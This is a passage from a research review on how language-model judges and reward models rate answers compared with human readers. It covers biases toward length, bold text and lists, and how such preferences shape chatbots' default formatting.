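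Even when a judge has the facts, its ratings depend on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations for requests that were refused on several grounds. An explanation of such a refusal can give a true reason and still be useless, because fixing that one problem would not get the request approved. Judges asked whether the reasons were correct gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Their ratings hardly distinguished advice that would work from advice that would not, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

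In the same prompt, the judges also had to say whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 on this question and Gemma-4-31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67. A strong judge can therefore answer a precise question about an explanation's consequences very well. But these figures compare the judges with an exact check, not with readers' opinions.

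### Length and bold text on arena data

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, examined which features of an answer separate judges from human voters. They took 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had six models judge the same pairs. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

judge's score = β × people's score + γ × feature

For a pair of answers, the feature is the difference between them, for example in length. γ is negative when the judge gives the feature less credit than people do, and positive when it gives more. A judge with a negative γ for length may still prefer longer answers, but less strongly than people do.

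| Judge | Length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |

The analysis tested 37 features for each judge, so Maia Polo and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. After the correction, the three gaps in the table remained significant for all six judges, and no other gap was significant for any judge. A gap for positive sentiment was significant only before the correction, and lists and headers showed no significant gap even then. The sizes of the gaps can't be compared between judges, because each judge's scores have their own scale.

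The length result could have another explanation. The statistical model attributes every difference between judges and people to the measured features, and none to other errors. If a judge picked winners at random, its scores would not help predict people's votes, but length still would, since voters tend to choose longer answers. Researchers using this model would conclude that the judge undervalues length, even though length has no effect on its choices. Real judges are better than this, but their errors could produce some of the same effect.

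Errors of this kind can't easily explain the result for bold text. Voters also tend to choose answers with more bold text, so random errors should make a judge appear to favor it less than voters do. The analysis found the opposite, which is fairly good evidence that these judges favor bold text more than voters do.

The gaps also depend on the task. On a second dataset, where people and models rated answers against detailed criteria, the length gap remained but the bold gap disappeared. On technical questions from the arena, no gap was significant, though the sample was smaller. This matters because explanations may be more like technical answers than like the jokes and stories that arena users also request.

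Soumik tested length more directly with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Only some of these judges therefore reward padding. This doesn't contradict the arena analysis, which tested only whether judges like length less than people do.

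### How little it takes to implant a preference

Concern about format goes back to Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed it, and asked models to choose between the two versions. Besides a model judge, they tested reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. A model with no preference would choose the version with the feature about 50% of the time:

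| | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured all four features, while the reward models agreed only on bold text. According to the paper's abstract, people also prefer all four, but according to its results section, people did not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. The evidence about people is also weaker, because it comes from ordinary arena votes between answers that differed in many ways.

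Zhang and colleagues then trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or lists. It chose the list version 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. This was at most about 500 pairs. The added pairs were the only ones in which these formats appeared, so nothing in the data contradicted them. In ordinary data, the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect.

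### From preferences to a default style

A slight preference among people comparing pairs of answers can grow into a chatbot's default style. In the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) data, the preferred answers to general questions were 8.7% longer than the rejected ones and had about 14% more list items.

Developers then train a reward model on these choices. It learns whatever helps to predict the winner, which can include length and lists as well as accuracy. Next, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Adding headings is easier than improving the reasoning, so the chatbot can end up with far more formatting than the raters ever saw. These are the average answers of one chatbot on a standard set of questions, before training and after training with two different reward models:

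| | Characters | Headings | List items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,828 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| English reward model | 6,920 | 6.6 | 16.5 |
| Multilingual reward model | 1,830 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With the English reward model, answers became almost four times as long. The multilingual model had almost no effect on length, and in its data the preferred answers were only 3.6% longer. Reward models therefore don't always make answers much longer, although the two datasets also differed in other ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also argues that the extra sections may help beginners, who can skip what they don't need.

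Finally, people and model judges compare answers from chatbots trained in this way. If half of all answers contain a list, half of randomly matched pairs have a list in only one answer. If 90% of answers contain a list, that share falls to 18%, and just 1% of pairs have no list in either answer. Raters then have few chances to choose a paragraph over a list, so new data does little to correct the old preference. This last step is an inference, because neither study collected new human preferences after the chatbots had changed.

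### What later work has confirmed

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) confirmed that reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training data, but lists don't show this clearly. A language model rewrote answers to add a feature, such as a list, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions contained any side effects of rewriting. Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. This is some of the more direct evidence that people like lists, though rewriting can still change the content.

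The reward models disagreed with people much more on jargon and vagueness, conflicting with the human majority in over half the pairs for each. The model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. A designer who used such models to choose explanations could end up with texts that sound expert or cover many points but tell readers little.

For formatting as a whole, Soumik found that four of five model judges preferred a version with Markdown (simple codes for headings, lists and bold text) to plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred it 57% of the time. That figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the smallest gap between the people and these four judges could be due to chance. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, preferred Markdown about as often as the people did. Together with the arena analysis, this suggests that model judges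 may overvalue bold text more than lists.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models' scores have correlated with length from the earliest systems to today's, and warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a new test made from arena comparisons in which people rejected the longer answer even though it had at least as much formatting.

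### When a judge can replace readers

Language models are most dependable as judges when the question has a checkable answer. *ReFormBench* (2026), for example, defines a bullet list by the presence of bullet markers, which a model, and often a simple program, can check for. This check shows whether the text followed the instruction, but not whether the reader wanted a list. Tone needs more care, because a model may recognise a text as formal when readers don't. PONTE's automatic evaluator has the same limitation.

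Judges can also help with well-defined questions about content. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), judges agreed closely with people on the final outputs (kappa 0.75 and 0.86) but less on whether a plan for testing an explanation was sound (0.48). *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found that judges matched people well on whether explanations of software failures gave the cause and a useful action, but not on whether they were brief enough, which people also disagreed about among themselves.

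Language models are less dependable as judges of perceived quality. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between model judges' ratings of self-explanations and people's ratings in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50, with a p-value of .10, which implies that the comparison covered only about twelve items. A comparison that small doesn't show that judges are useless for this purpose, but it gives no good reason to rely on them.

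A reasonable compromise is to use language models to discard the weakest versions and have readers compare the rest. Readers are still needed to find out whether a tone seems appropriate, whether a text feels written for them, and whether the writing leads them to accept wrong answers. A model can try to predict these reactions, but its predictions have to be checked against people's responses.

A few human ratings can also improve a judge. Maia Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 ratings to adjust judges' scores, which brought the scores closer to people's. But the ratings have to come from the intended readers. An adjustment based on arena votes would make a judge better at predicting what arena voters prefer, and they may have quite different preferences from a patient reading about a change in medication.
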